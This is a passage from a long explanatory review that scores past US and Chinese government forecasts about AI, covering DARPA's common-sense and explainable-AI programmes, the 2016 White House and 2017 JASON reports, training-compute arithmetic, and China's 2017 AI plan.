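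- **An infant strand.** Teams would build models that learn from experience, as a child does, and match what children can do by the age of 18 months. The models would cover objects, agents (anything that acts on purpose) and places.
- **A knowledge strand.** Teams would build a service that learned by reading the Web, "like a research librarian", and could answer questions that an average American adult of 2018 could answer.

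DARPA wanted both strands to end in a service that other AI systems could consult, for example to check whether an action they were planning was reasonable. It set these targets for the end of each year:

| Year | Knowledge strand: correct answers on every question set | Infant strand: milestones matched when predicting events | When learning about something new | When solving problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
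| 1 | 50% | 30% | No target | No target |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 30% | No target |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% |

These figures are unusually precise forecasts rather than goals, because DARPA described them as "the expected pace of technology development" and said it did not intend to base funding decisions mainly on them.

### SWAG and the week before the call

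The Allen Institute was to supply five sets of questions for the knowledge strand. Only one, SWAG, existed when DARPA issued the call.

Each SWAG question gives the caption of a moment in a video, the start of the next caption and four possible endings. In one, a woman takes a seat at a piano, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one of the wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) took the right endings from real captions and used a language model to write 1,023 candidates for the wrong ones.

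A computer might spot the machine-written endings by their style, without understanding them. To prevent this, the team trained simple classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. It replaced the generated endings that were easy to spot with ones that fooled the classifiers, and repeated the process until the classifiers did little better than guessing. Crowd workers then checked the results. The finished set had 113,000 questions and cost $23,000.

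On a sample of 100 questions, five crowd workers voting together got 88% right, and one of the researchers got 85%. Guessing would get 25%. The best model the team tried scored 59.2%, so DARPA's first-year target was already below a published score on the only question set that existed.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) also beat the fourth-year target before the call came out. Its results were posted on 11 October, eight days before DARPA issued the call. Google researchers pretrained BERT, a transformer, on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. After further training on SWAG's own questions, it scored 86.3%. The paper also lists a score of 78.0% for OpenAI's first GPT model, which was above DARPA's third-year target.

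The date DARPA forecast for SWAG was more than four and a half years too late. DARPA may well have set its numbers before it could have seen BERT's result, but that only shows how quickly such numbers went out of date in 2018.

### HellaSwag and the other question sets

Some of the same researchers then investigated how BERT had done so well. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) retrained it on damaged versions of SWAG. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8% when they removed the first caption and left only the four endings. When they kept the caption but shuffled the words within each ending, accuracy fell by less than ten points. When they removed the caption and shuffled the words, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best model had scored on the intact questions a few months earlier.

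BERT could often pick the right ending to a video description even with the beginning removed and the words of the endings scrambled, so it could not have been working out what happened next. It had mostly learned to recognise the style of the machine-written endings, which the dataset's filtering was supposed to prevent. Both the filters and the language model that wrote the endings were too weak. Zellers and colleagues concluded that models like BERT were "rapid surface learners" of a particular dataset.

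HellaSwag repeats the SWAG procedure with stronger models. OpenAI's GPT generated the wrong endings, BERT filtered them, and the dataset adds longer passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. One wrong ending advises drivers to wait at most two seconds at a red light. People got 95.6% of the questions right and BERT got 47.3%, just below DARPA's target for the first year. A BERT model trained on SWAG instead of HellaSwag got 34.6%.

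The team also estimated how much computing time it would take to close the gap. They plotted existing models' scores against the computing time used to pretrain them and extended the line to human level. The estimate was a billion hours on a fast graphics chip of the time, or more than 100,000 years, assuming no improvement in algorithms or hardware.

Twenty-two months later, *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) reported 93.9%. Using a billion hours in that time would have required about 62,000 of those chips running day and night. Because of its condition, the estimate doesn't count as a failed forecast, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to plan a research budget.

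UNICORN started from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues trained it first on six common-sense tests together, then on individual tests. They also reported results for three of DARPA's other sets.

| Question set | What it asks | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | What happens next in a video? | 86.3% (BERT) | October 2018 |
| HellaSwag | The same, plus how-to articles, with harder wrong answers | 93.9% (UNICORN) | March 2021 |
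| Abductive inference | Which explanation best connects the start and end of a story? | 87.3% (UNICORN) | March 2021 |
| Physical interaction | How do everyday objects behave? | 90.1% (UNICORN) | March 2021 |
| Social interaction | How do people behave and react? | 83.2% (UNICORN) | March 2021 |

All of these are above 80%, DARPA's figure for June 2023, so DARPA's date for the four text sets was too late by at least two years and three months. Its fifth set asked about images, and UNICORN was tested only on text, so these results don't cover that set.

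A special common-sense system was not always necessary. After ordinary training on each set of questions, a much smaller T5 with 770 million parameters scored 82.8% on HellaSwag and 80.2% on the physical questions, though on development questions, not the final test. It fell short on the abductive questions (77.8%) and the social questions (73.8%).

DARPA was half right about how machines would acquire common sense. It expected them to learn common knowledge by reading, and pretraining on text did supply most of what these models needed. But it also asked for a "commonsense knowledge repository", a store of facts that a service could look up, and the successful models had no such store. Lourie and colleagues tried adding two existing ones, ConceptNet and ATOMIC, which list everyday facts and relations. These made little difference except on the social questions, perhaps because that test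 was built using ATOMIC. The team warned that a different training method might have made better use of them.

DARPA let applicants use any technique, and some continued to use explicitly represented knowledge. In June 2022, more than a year after UNICORN, DARPA (2022) reported that researchers in the programme were building a large "machine-authored, symbolic knowledge base".

### What a saturated benchmark can show

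Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum, or to human performance, that it can no longer distinguish between those systems. SWAG was saturated about two months after publication. HellaSwag was saturated in less than two years, by which time UNICORN's score was less than two percentage points from the human score.

The speed is evidence of progress. Researchers chose HellaSwag's questions because BERT got them wrong and people did not, which removed the easiest stylistic clues, and UNICORN still answered nearly all of them correctly. But the low starting point somewhat exaggerates the progress, because a test built to defeat one model makes that model look worse than it is. When Zellers and colleagues filtered some of the questions with a smaller version of BERT instead, the larger version scored 63%.

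A high benchmark score does not show that a model has common sense. BERT scored nearly as well as humans on SWAG, but with the same training it scored only 28% on WikiHow articles, where guessing would score 25%. Zellers and colleagues warned that the same could happen with HellaSwag, because future models might find patterns in the wrong answers that BERT could not. Lourie and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even GPT-3 made "nonsensical" mistakes.

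UNICORN had also trained on many labelled examples from each test, so its scores measure how well a model can learn a kind of question. DARPA wanted systems that could adapt to new situations without much special training, and GPT-3's success with invented words is better evidence of that ability.

Zellers and colleagues proposed a stricter standard. When models master a dataset, researchers should use the latest models to build a harder one, and should consider the task solved only when they can no longer build a set that people find easy and machines find hard. An 80% target on a fixed set of questions cannot measure this. DARPA had allowed for new question sets as the systems improved, but its published targets did not depend on how hard those sets would be or how many options each question would have. On a test with two choices, for instance, guessing would have been enough to meet the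 first-year target of 50%.

DARPA justified Machine Common Sense by saying that machines without common sense could not communicate naturally with people. This reasoning can be scored without settling how much common sense language models have, because ChatGPT was conversing naturally with people in 2022. If the models had learned enough common sense from text by then, DARPA was right that it mattered but wrong that it would need a separate service. If they had not, natural conversation did not depend on common sense.

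### The infant strand

The knowledge strand tested what adults can put into words, but babies know a lot about the world before they can speak. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) based the infant strand on the theory of core knowledge, which holds that a few basic abilities, such as reasoning about objects and other people's goals, appear early and support everything a child learns later. Researchers could use the known order in which these abilities appear as a list of milestones.

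DARPA wanted to test the models the way psychologists test babies. Babies look longer at events that break the usual rules of the world, such as a toy vanishing, and psychologists infer from the longer look that the baby expected something else. They call this violation of expectation. Models have no gaze to measure, so the teams programmed them to signal when a video looked impossible.

Moore, Oakes and colleagues, who were on the evaluation team, described one of the tests in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An object crosses a room and passes behind two screens. In the possible version it comes into view between them, and in the impossible version it does not, but still emerges from behind the second screen. Other versions have no screens, use an object the model has never seen, or have someone toss the object instead of sliding it. Together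 the variations make 24 conditions, which help the evaluators see which feature of a scene causes a failure.

These tests avoided SWAG's main weakness. The evaluators gave the teams a program for making practice scenes, but it could make only possible ones and left out some of the shapes, sizes and movements used in the real tests. Because models saw no impossible scenes in training, they could not learn the style of those scenes.

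Moore and colleagues reported modest results. On average the models did better with objects that stayed in view than with objects that went behind screens, and better with sliding objects than with tossed ones. Some models handled unfamiliar objects better than others did. Every model was more likely to call a possible scene impossible than to call an impossible scene possible, a bias that had appeared in all the tests of object knowledge so far. A system that called every scene impossible would catch all the impossible ones, so the evaluators added scenes in which almost nothing happened, to measure how often each model wrongly called a scene impossible.

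In June 2022 DARPA announced results from three robot projects. Researchers at Berkeley had built a four-legged robot that adapted its walk to changing ground. Oregon State's two-legged robot, Cassie, could walk on a treadmill for several minutes carrying loads such as sloshing liquid, which had previously made it fall over at once. A robot hand from the University of Utah picked up unfamiliar objects more than 93% of the time, against 78% for existing methods. All three had learned in simulation. These abilities are useful, and toddlers have to acquire something like them, but none of the figures gives the percentage of infant milestones met.

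Moore and colleagues described the design of the tests and deliberately left out the models' overall results. They had eight looking-time tests in 2022 and expected to have about 40 tests of various kinds when the programme ended in 2024, a year later than DARPA had first planned. In *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, a talk billed as a post-mortem of the programme, Moore promised to discuss weaknesses of current AI that the programme had highlighted, but the abstract gives no pass rates. Without them, nobody outside the programme can say whether the models matched 80% of the prediction milestones, so the infant targets cannot be scored.

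DARPA also defined success inconsistently in the call. It wrote that it expected the models to duplicate the abilities of an 18-month-old by the end of the programme, but its targets for the final year required them to meet only half of the problem-solving milestones.

Some of the teams held a view of AI that was already out of date. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release "Common Sense AI" dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) described the group's approach as neurosymbolic, like the research DARPA later funded through ANSR. It justified the work on the grounds that a model with superhuman ability at one task had to start learning from scratch to be as good at another. GPT-3, which had been public for a year, was superhuman at very little but did not have to start from scratch on each new task.

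### What Explainable AI set out to do

Explainable AI's idea of success was close to Launchbury's cat example. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) presents it in a diagram where today's system labels a picture as a cat with a probability of 0.93, and tomorrow's also lists the animal's fur, whiskers and claws. David Gunning ran the programme and later started Machine Common Sense.

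DARPA defined an explainable system as one that can give its reasons, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue and operators sending autonomous vehicles on missions.

Gunning and Aha thought there was a tension between accuracy and clarity. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, are easy to follow but less accurate, and deep networks are the opposite. DARPA funded three ways around the problem:

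- **Deep explanation** changes a deep network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains a second network to describe what the first one is doing.
- **Interpretable models** replace the network with a method whose structure people can read, such as a model of causes and effects.
- **Model induction** leaves the original system alone and treats it as a black box. Researchers vary the inputs, watch the outputs and fit a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

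Eleven teams worked on these methods, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The twelfth team's work mattered because the oldest AI systems could already list every step of their reasoning, but users had not found the lists very helpful.

Gunning and Aha argued that nobody could judge an explanation without trying it on people. In the planned tests, people would do the same task under four conditions: with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a standard system that could not explain itself. Researchers would measure whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, did the task better, and trusted the system when they should. This is a stronger design than a fixed target score because it has a comparison group and scores cannot hit a ceiling in the same way.

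### What the user studies found

By July 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part, some 10,800 of them without supervision, for instance through online crowd work. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarised what DARPA learned from them.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make them do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. This is probably the most useful finding for DARPA, because its analysts and operators most need to know when not to trust the AI.

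In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw examples that an AI system had selected to explain why it had diagnosed a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the system's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Predicting what a system will do was one of the programme's measures of understanding, and a doctor who can foresee a system's mistakes can work around them.

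Explanations also had technical uses. Berkeley researchers compared the parts of an image that a classifier relied on with the evidence it had relied on in training, and used any mismatch to correct its answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These small gains go against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explanation. At Carnegie Mellon, a person using an explanation tool was better than the automated systems of September 2020 at finding classifiers sabotaged through their training data.

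Turek also reported that letting users advise a system raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. The programme aimed for appropriate trust, so more trust is not necessarily a success. Someone who trusts a bad system more because it gives reasons for its decisions is worse off.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, a 2021 account by one of the programme's teams, is less positive. Its lessons come mostly from agents trained by reinforcement learning. Many that appeared to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain. Models of cause and effect allowed rich explanations, but it was not always clear how to present them, and each had to be carefully tailored to its situation. An honest explanation of an agent's behaviour may be that it has no stable strategy.

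DARPA set a goal for Explainable AI rather than making a forecast, and it met part of that goal. The programme produced a range of methods and an unusually large body of evidence about how people use them. Such evidence remained rare, and researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory later criticised the field for seldom testing explanations on people. But DARPA had wanted users to be able to understand "the emerging generation" of AI systems, which turned out to be large language models. The programme's test problems were classifying images and video and controlling simulated vehicles and game players. In 2026 DARPA was still looking for ways to explain large language models.

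## What US government advisers said about general AI: the White House and JASON reports

DARPA's wave model sorted AI by technique and included no date for machines that could match people. Two other groups of government advisers did consider when such machines might arrive. The White House published the first report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in October 2016. The council coordinates science policy across federal departments, and its report covered the whole field, from drones to education. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) followed three months later. The Pentagon's research office had asked the JASON panel to explain the recent advances and say whether they brought general AI any nearer.

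The White House and JASON both thought general AI was distant and that the government did not need to do much about it yet. The period their forecast covers has not ended, but the reasons they gave for it can already be scored.

### The "broad chasm"

The council described narrow AI as a collection of separate problems, such as playing strategic games, translating text and recognising images. General AI would behave at least as intelligently as a person on every kind of cognitive task. The council saw a "broad chasm" between the two, and thought researchers had made little progress in decades of trying to reach general AI by extending narrow systems. It explained in a footnote that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could generalise a single solution.

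The council agreed with the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was "at least decades" away. In the covering letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would have broad intelligence comparable to people's within 20 years, or before October 2036.

The council's own evidence was weaker than this. Its footnote on dates gave a range of expert opinion from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries later. The footnote also gave examples of past over-optimism. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Early hopes for machine translation were also too optimistic. These examples are good reasons to doubt early dates, but they don't show that late dates are right.

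Later in the same document, the council cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Half of the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Anyone who gives even odds by 2040 must give a substantial chance by 2036, so the typical respondent can't have thought it very unlikely within 20 years. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for a probability of 5% to 20%. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain but did not say the same of its own. It also cited a review in which technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss.

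In a companion research plan dated one day after the covering letter, the council wrote that there was "no general consensus", although most AI researchers believed general AI was decades away.

### Scoring the date and the reason

Today's systems fall short of the council's definition, which requires them to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. In November 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community blog published the certification that the proof is correct. But in the same month METR found that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. "Very unlikely" now looks overconfident, but the forecast has almost ten years to run.

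The council's reason for the date proved wrong within four years. Nobody before 2016 had turned a narrow system into a broad one, and the council expected that to continue. In 2016, a program that predicts the next word was a narrow tool, useful mainly as a part of speech recognisers and translation systems. OpenAI made a much larger one, trained it on much more text and got GPT-3, which extended a narrow system and did not need a new method for each application.

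The council had only two categories, narrow and general AI, and GPT-3 fits neither because it was far too broad to be narrow AI and far too unreliable to be general AI. It could be argued that the chasm is still there, since no system has reached general AI, but nearly everything that made AI important after 2022 falls between the two categories. The White House report gave readers no reason to expect this middle ground.

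The council handled one part of the problem well. It asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching, and reported three kinds of answer:

- **One system does a wider range of loosely defined tasks.** The council's example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Language models have the breadth, but they do not do the cleaning.
- **One method covers jobs that used to need several.** GPT-3 met this in 2020, at least for work with text.
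- **Learning transfers from one task to another.** In the council's example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish would then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Chatbots now do all of these with no extra training for each.

It recommended that a subcommittee track such milestones and update the list as the experts' views changed. Anyone who followed this advice would have had good reason in 2020 to reconsider the estimate of "at least decades". The council also warned that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. That has happened, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's 2026 assessment showed.

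The council did not think its policies depended on when general AI would arrive. It argued that near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not fears of superintelligent machines were justified. Either way, the government should address present problems of safety, security and privacy, and fund longer-term research. This is reasonable if general AI is far away, because there is time to change course. The argument weakens as general AI gets closer, so the council's policies depended on its forecast more than it admitted.

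### The three waves in the White House research plan

The companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), did adopt DARPA's three waves, and its account of the state of the field begins with them. Much of its description of the third wave matches Prabhakar's slides nearly word for word. Launchbury sat on the task force that wrote the plan.

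The task force was more cautious than DARPA about the third wave, calling it only "possible", but it described a larger role for it. Prabhakar had promised systems that adapt to context. The task force described the third wave as the way beyond narrow AI, and suggested that explanatory models could give machines something like understanding and so more general abilities. Like DARPA, it was wrong about the technical route, because second-wave methods produced the more general abilities first.

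The plan was also wrong about who would build general systems. It proposed spending federal money on research that industry was unlikely to do, and it included general-purpose AI on the view that this would need a long, sustained effort. The list of topics is an agenda, but it rested on a forecast about industry, and that forecast failed. Companies built the broad systems, and in 2025 they produced over 90% of notable frontier models, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. The main White House report was more accurate, since it predicted that the private sector would be the main engine of progress. The whole federal budget for unclassified AI research in 2015 was about $1.1 billion.

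### JASON and the Stanford panel

The Pentagon asked JASON whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines with general intelligence. The panel answered "Generally speaking, no", because progress, though enormous, was still "domain specific". It saw a revolution under way in AI but no sign of one in general AI. Five months later, a Google team published the transformer architecture.

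JASON supported its view by quoting the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that publishes a report on the field every few years. The first report, from September 2016, looked ahead to life in a typical North American city in 2030. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) contains the clearest statement from that time of the view that AI was narrow. The panel found no "general purpose" AI, and wrote that each application "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". This was true of the systems its members knew, but it stopped being true in 2020, when people could give GPT-3 a new task by typing an instruction.

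In the passage about danger that JASON quoted, the Stanford panel thought it unlikely that anyone would soon develop machines with long-term goals of their own. This claim can't be scored. "Soon" has no date, and fair readers could disagree about whether today's agents have goals of their own, since they work towards a goal for hours but a person usually sets it.

According to *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the third AI100 report came out in November 2026 and found that AI had advanced faster than expected and that governance had not kept up.

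JASON, AI100 and the White House agreed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they did not reach their views independently. The council cited AI100, which JASON also quoted. Launchbury helped write the White House research plan and briefed JASON, as did Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation, who co-chaired the plan's task force. Of the seventeen people who briefed JASON, only Peter Norvig of Google worked for a company.

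### JASON's findings on technique

JASON expected AI progress to stay domain specific because of a pattern in the field's history. In 1997 the *New York Times* predicted that a computer victory over a human Go champion would show AI becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo won in 2016, but it could only play Go. The machine that had won at chess was also special-purpose. JASON concluded that tasks which seem to require general intelligence can usually be done by methods without it. That was a sensible conclusion from the cases available, but the next big success did not follow the pattern.

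In one passage the panel came close to seeing this. It asked whether a passer-by in a photograph of a street musician was about to put money in the tip bag. No system of 2016 could discuss that question, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so, given a dataset covering a wide enough range of human activity. The panel also saw no clear line between what machines could already do and what seemed to need general intelligence. This passage was much more accurate than the panel's formal findings and roughly describes what happened, except that the data was mostly text.

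JASON's finding on training data went wrong in a similar way. It reported that neural networks depended "today" on large labelled datasets, and that other methods could replace labels only in special cases. This was accurate in 2016, but the panel had also described the method that would make labels unnecessary. In a chapter on small datasets, it explained that a network can learn a language model by reading sentences one word at a time and predicting the next word. The network then holds a representation of everything it has read so far, which it can use to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. JASON did not point out that every sentence ever written could serve as training data. It also recommended that the Pentagon pay to label its own data, which still makes sense for unusual military images but would not have led to a language model.

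The panel expected deep learning to become a building block in hybrid systems, and found that hybrids showed "great promise". This is hard to fault under JASON's definition, which counted almost any combination as a hybrid, including AlphaGo and a pair of neural networks that train by competing with each other. A chatbot that searches the web would also qualify. Marcus uses a narrower definition when he praises Claude Code as a hybrid, because he requires explicit rules and logic. JASON's category covers both a purely neural system and the kind Marcus prefers, so its finding can't settle the argument between the two approaches and can't be scored.

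JASON's case for adding other methods is still unsettled. The *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) presents the 2026 panel's view that scaling is reaching its limits, which would strengthen that case. But METR's measurements from the same month show that the length of task models can finish was still growing exponentially. Both could be right if the recent gains come largely from reinforcement learning and better tools rather than larger pretraining runs.

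JASON also praised Bayesian models, which start from explicit assumptions about how the data arises and update them as evidence comes in. The panel liked them mainly because they need much less data. One example was the handwriting program Launchbury admired. Another was NET-VISA, which looked for secret nuclear tests in the signals from 147 seismic stations around the world. Stuart Russell and colleagues designed it to flag anything that did not fit their description of a natural earthquake. JASON expected it to cut the number of missed nuclear events by about 60%. This is a good use of the method, because nuclear tests are so rare that there are few examples to learn from. But the panel's verdict on Bayesian models in general, "innovative and fruitful", can't be scored because it doesn't predict a specific event.

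In a less noticed but more definite part of the report, JASON listed five areas that it did not think were "poised to leap forward", including capturing experts' judgment by hand, computing directly on symbolic descriptions of the world, and imitating the brain's way of thinking. The panel admitted that each choice was debatable, but the choices were mostly right, since none of the five areas produced the broad systems that followed. JASON was also mildly disagreeing with DARPA, whose third wave needed richer models of the world than deep learning supplied.

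### JASON's findings on use and funding

JASON recommended that the Pentagon keep its spending on general AI "modest" and put more into systems that help people do their work. This advice can't be scored, but the reason for it can. JASON said general AI was not advancing quickly, which was correct for the research that then went by that name. The specialists who briefed JASON on it included John Laird, whose "cognitive architecture" approach tries to build a mind from designed parts. More money for such work would probably not have produced a language model. JASON's mistake was to treat general AI as a small field separate from deep learning, which later produced the general systems.

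The panel contradicted itself on self-driving cars. In its summary, it said that deep learning had made them practical and that policy now held them back more than technology did. In a later chapter, it said that their performance was only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions, and described cars confused by snow, old lane markings and windblown dustbins. For military vehicles, it expected at least a decade of hard work and thought driver assistance more likely than full autonomy. Driverless cars have spread slowly, so the later chapter was more accurate.

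The panel's warnings about reliability have held up best. It noted that deep learning was weak on reliability, maintainability, verifiability and similar engineering qualities, and thought the weakness might be built in. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which depend on the training data and even the order in which the network sees it. Two networks trained for the same job will probably disagree in rare cases, and nobody can check the response to every possible input. JASON used a scheme from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, in which a field moves from craft to commercial practice to professional engineering with a science behind it, and placed deep learning early in the second stage. DARPA's 2026 list of unsolved problems suggests that it has not yet reached the third.

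### The arithmetic of a training run

JASON's tenth finding was that cutting-edge research was increasingly possible only for large organisations with large datasets and many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training. This was right, and it is the best forecast in either report of who would build advanced AI. But the panel's own figures show that it had little idea how large those organisations would have to be.

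It multiplied three numbers to estimate how many operations training a network would take. A training set had a million to a hundred million examples, the network went through it a thousand times or more, and each pass over one example took 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ operations. The low end is 10⁶ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ operations, and the high end is 10⁸ × 10³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²¹. A fast GPU of the time could do about 10¹³ operations a second, so one chip would take between a day and three years.

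JASON also reported that, in practice, researchers designed networks they could train in no more than two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs. Two weeks is about 1.2 million seconds, so 16 GPUs running at a full speed of 10¹³ operations per second each provide about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, and eight provide half as much. Anything near the top of JASON's range was therefore already out of reach for an ordinary team, since 10²¹ operations would have kept 16 GPUs busy for more than ten weeks.

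A rule of thumb gives the comparable figure for GPT-3. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments, so its training took about 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or 3 × 10²³, operations. Companies rarely publish this figure for newer models, so the last two rows of the table use Epoch AI's estimates.

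| Training run | Operations | GPUs of 2016 needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| JASON's low end | 10¹⁸ | 1 (in about a day) |
| JASON's high end | 10²¹ | about 80 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | about 26,000 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 1.7 million |
| Grok 4, xAI (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 41 million |

Training Grok 4 took roughly 500,000 times as many operations as the largest run JASON considered. The largest models of 2026 have probably used even more.

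Researchers who kept training runs to two weeks on 16 GPUs could not have run the experiment that changed the field. Brown and colleagues trained eight models on the same amount of text and found that abilities appear as the model grows. Sixteen of JASON's GPUs, running at full speed, would have needed about 16 days to train the smallest model, which had 125 million parameters, so a team limited to two weeks would have stopped at roughly that size. The 13-billion-parameter model, which still got half of its two-digit additions wrong, would have taken more than four years, and GPT-3 itself would have taken about 62 years.

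JASON knew that larger networks and datasets gave better results, and wrote that available hardware was the main limit on both. It calculated that doubling the network and the data together would quadruple the training time, so hardware would have to become four times as fast to keep training within two weeks. It also noted that each new generation of chip-making gave about 20% more operations for the same energy, down from 180%. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes eight generations. The panel looked to better chip designs and more efficient networks to make up the difference.

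All of this arithmetic holds the number of chips and the length of the run fixed, but companies changed both. JASON had evidence that they could, since its report mentioned that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had spread training over 128 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. The report cited a paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. JASON did not forecast that chip counts and run lengths would stay the same, so this is not scored as a failed forecast. But it treated a budget limit as a technical one, and a reader would have concluded that progress depended on faster chips when it depended much more on someone being willing to buy thousands of them.

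### Dissent at the time

Two reviews of the White House report came out within weeks. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (Bundy, 2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, called narrow systems "idiot savants" and saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future. He thought the council had been wise to ignore the idea of machines overtaking humanity. He faulted it for not saying how to get explanations out of machine-learning systems, although doctors cannot responsibly accept a diagnosis without an explanation. He also faulted it for saying little about companies collecting personal data, and thought it underestimated how fast AI might disrupt work, including professional work.

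Bundy also wanted the public to understand the difference between narrow and general AI. People tend to assume that a machine that excels at Go could at least cope with driving a car, because that is how intelligence works in animals and people. His advice was good in 2016 but became poor once the most widely used systems could do many different things. A milder version still applies, because a model that can prove a theorem may be bad at judging an argument.

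Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the central forecast. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, mocked the comparison of AI with mobile computing that the council had repeated, and thought the right comparison was the evolution of the human brain. His main argument was that minds have a physical basis, so technology will eventually produce brains as good as ours or better. This is a reason to expect general AI at some point, but it does not bear on whether the council was right about the next 20 years, and Hibbard gave no date of his own.

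Hibbard's remarks about the near future were much more useful. He wrote that the richest data companies were working hard on machines that could converse as well as people do, and he expected people to adopt these machines as constant, intimate companions that could manipulate them. He correctly expected conversation to come early and identified the kind of company that would build it, and ChatGPT appeared six years and three days after he wrote. He said nothing about the technical route, gave less technical detail than JASON, and made a weaker general argument than he thought, but he paid attention to what the companies were trying to build.

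## China's 2017 plan and its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, nine months after the White House report. The White House and JASON reports described the state of AI and recommended research, while the Chinese plan set dates and monetary targets for a whole industry. DigiChina, a project now at Stanford that translates Chinese technology policy, published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), on 1 August.

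The plan has three steps:

| By | Main aims | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries; make AI a new source of growth | Over 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion at the time) | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; lead the world in some technologies; make AI the main driver of industrial upgrading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
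| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications; become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Each step also included laws and ethical rules, starting with a few areas by 2020. The plan consists almost entirely of goals, so the fair test is whether China met them. This is harder to judge for the sums of money, because the State Council did not define "core" or "related".

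In its 2017 plan, the State Council said that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents, but acknowledged that it lacked major original results in theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The council also claimed that China already led the world in recognising speech and images.

Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden, thought the plan lacked a clear aim. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), he compared it to a list for Santa, in contrast to the Moon landing, which had one simple objective. He thought some passages were there only to satisfy rival parts of the bureaucracy, but he expected the government to spend heavily on carrying out the plan.

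### What the planners expected of language

The State Council named eight areas of basic theory. Five were big data, the coordination of autonomous machines, advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. The other three were "cross-media" intelligence, which combines text, pictures and sound; "hybrid enhanced" intelligence, which combines people's thinking with machines'; and "swarm" intelligence, which mostly meant large numbers of people solving problems together over the internet.

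A second list named eight key technologies, with natural language processing last, after virtual reality. The order may not have been a ranking, and elsewhere the State Council called for models with language understanding "at the core". It also wanted people and machines to communicate freely, and machines to understand and generate text in many languages, styles and subjects, which is a fair description of what ChatGPT did five years later.

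Language models took a different route, though. They did not need the breakthroughs that the plan called for in grammar, in symbols for words and concepts, and in the analysis of meaning. They also did not need the plan's "knowledge maps", networks of linked facts with billions of entries, which resemble the store of common-sense facts that DARPA asked for a year later.

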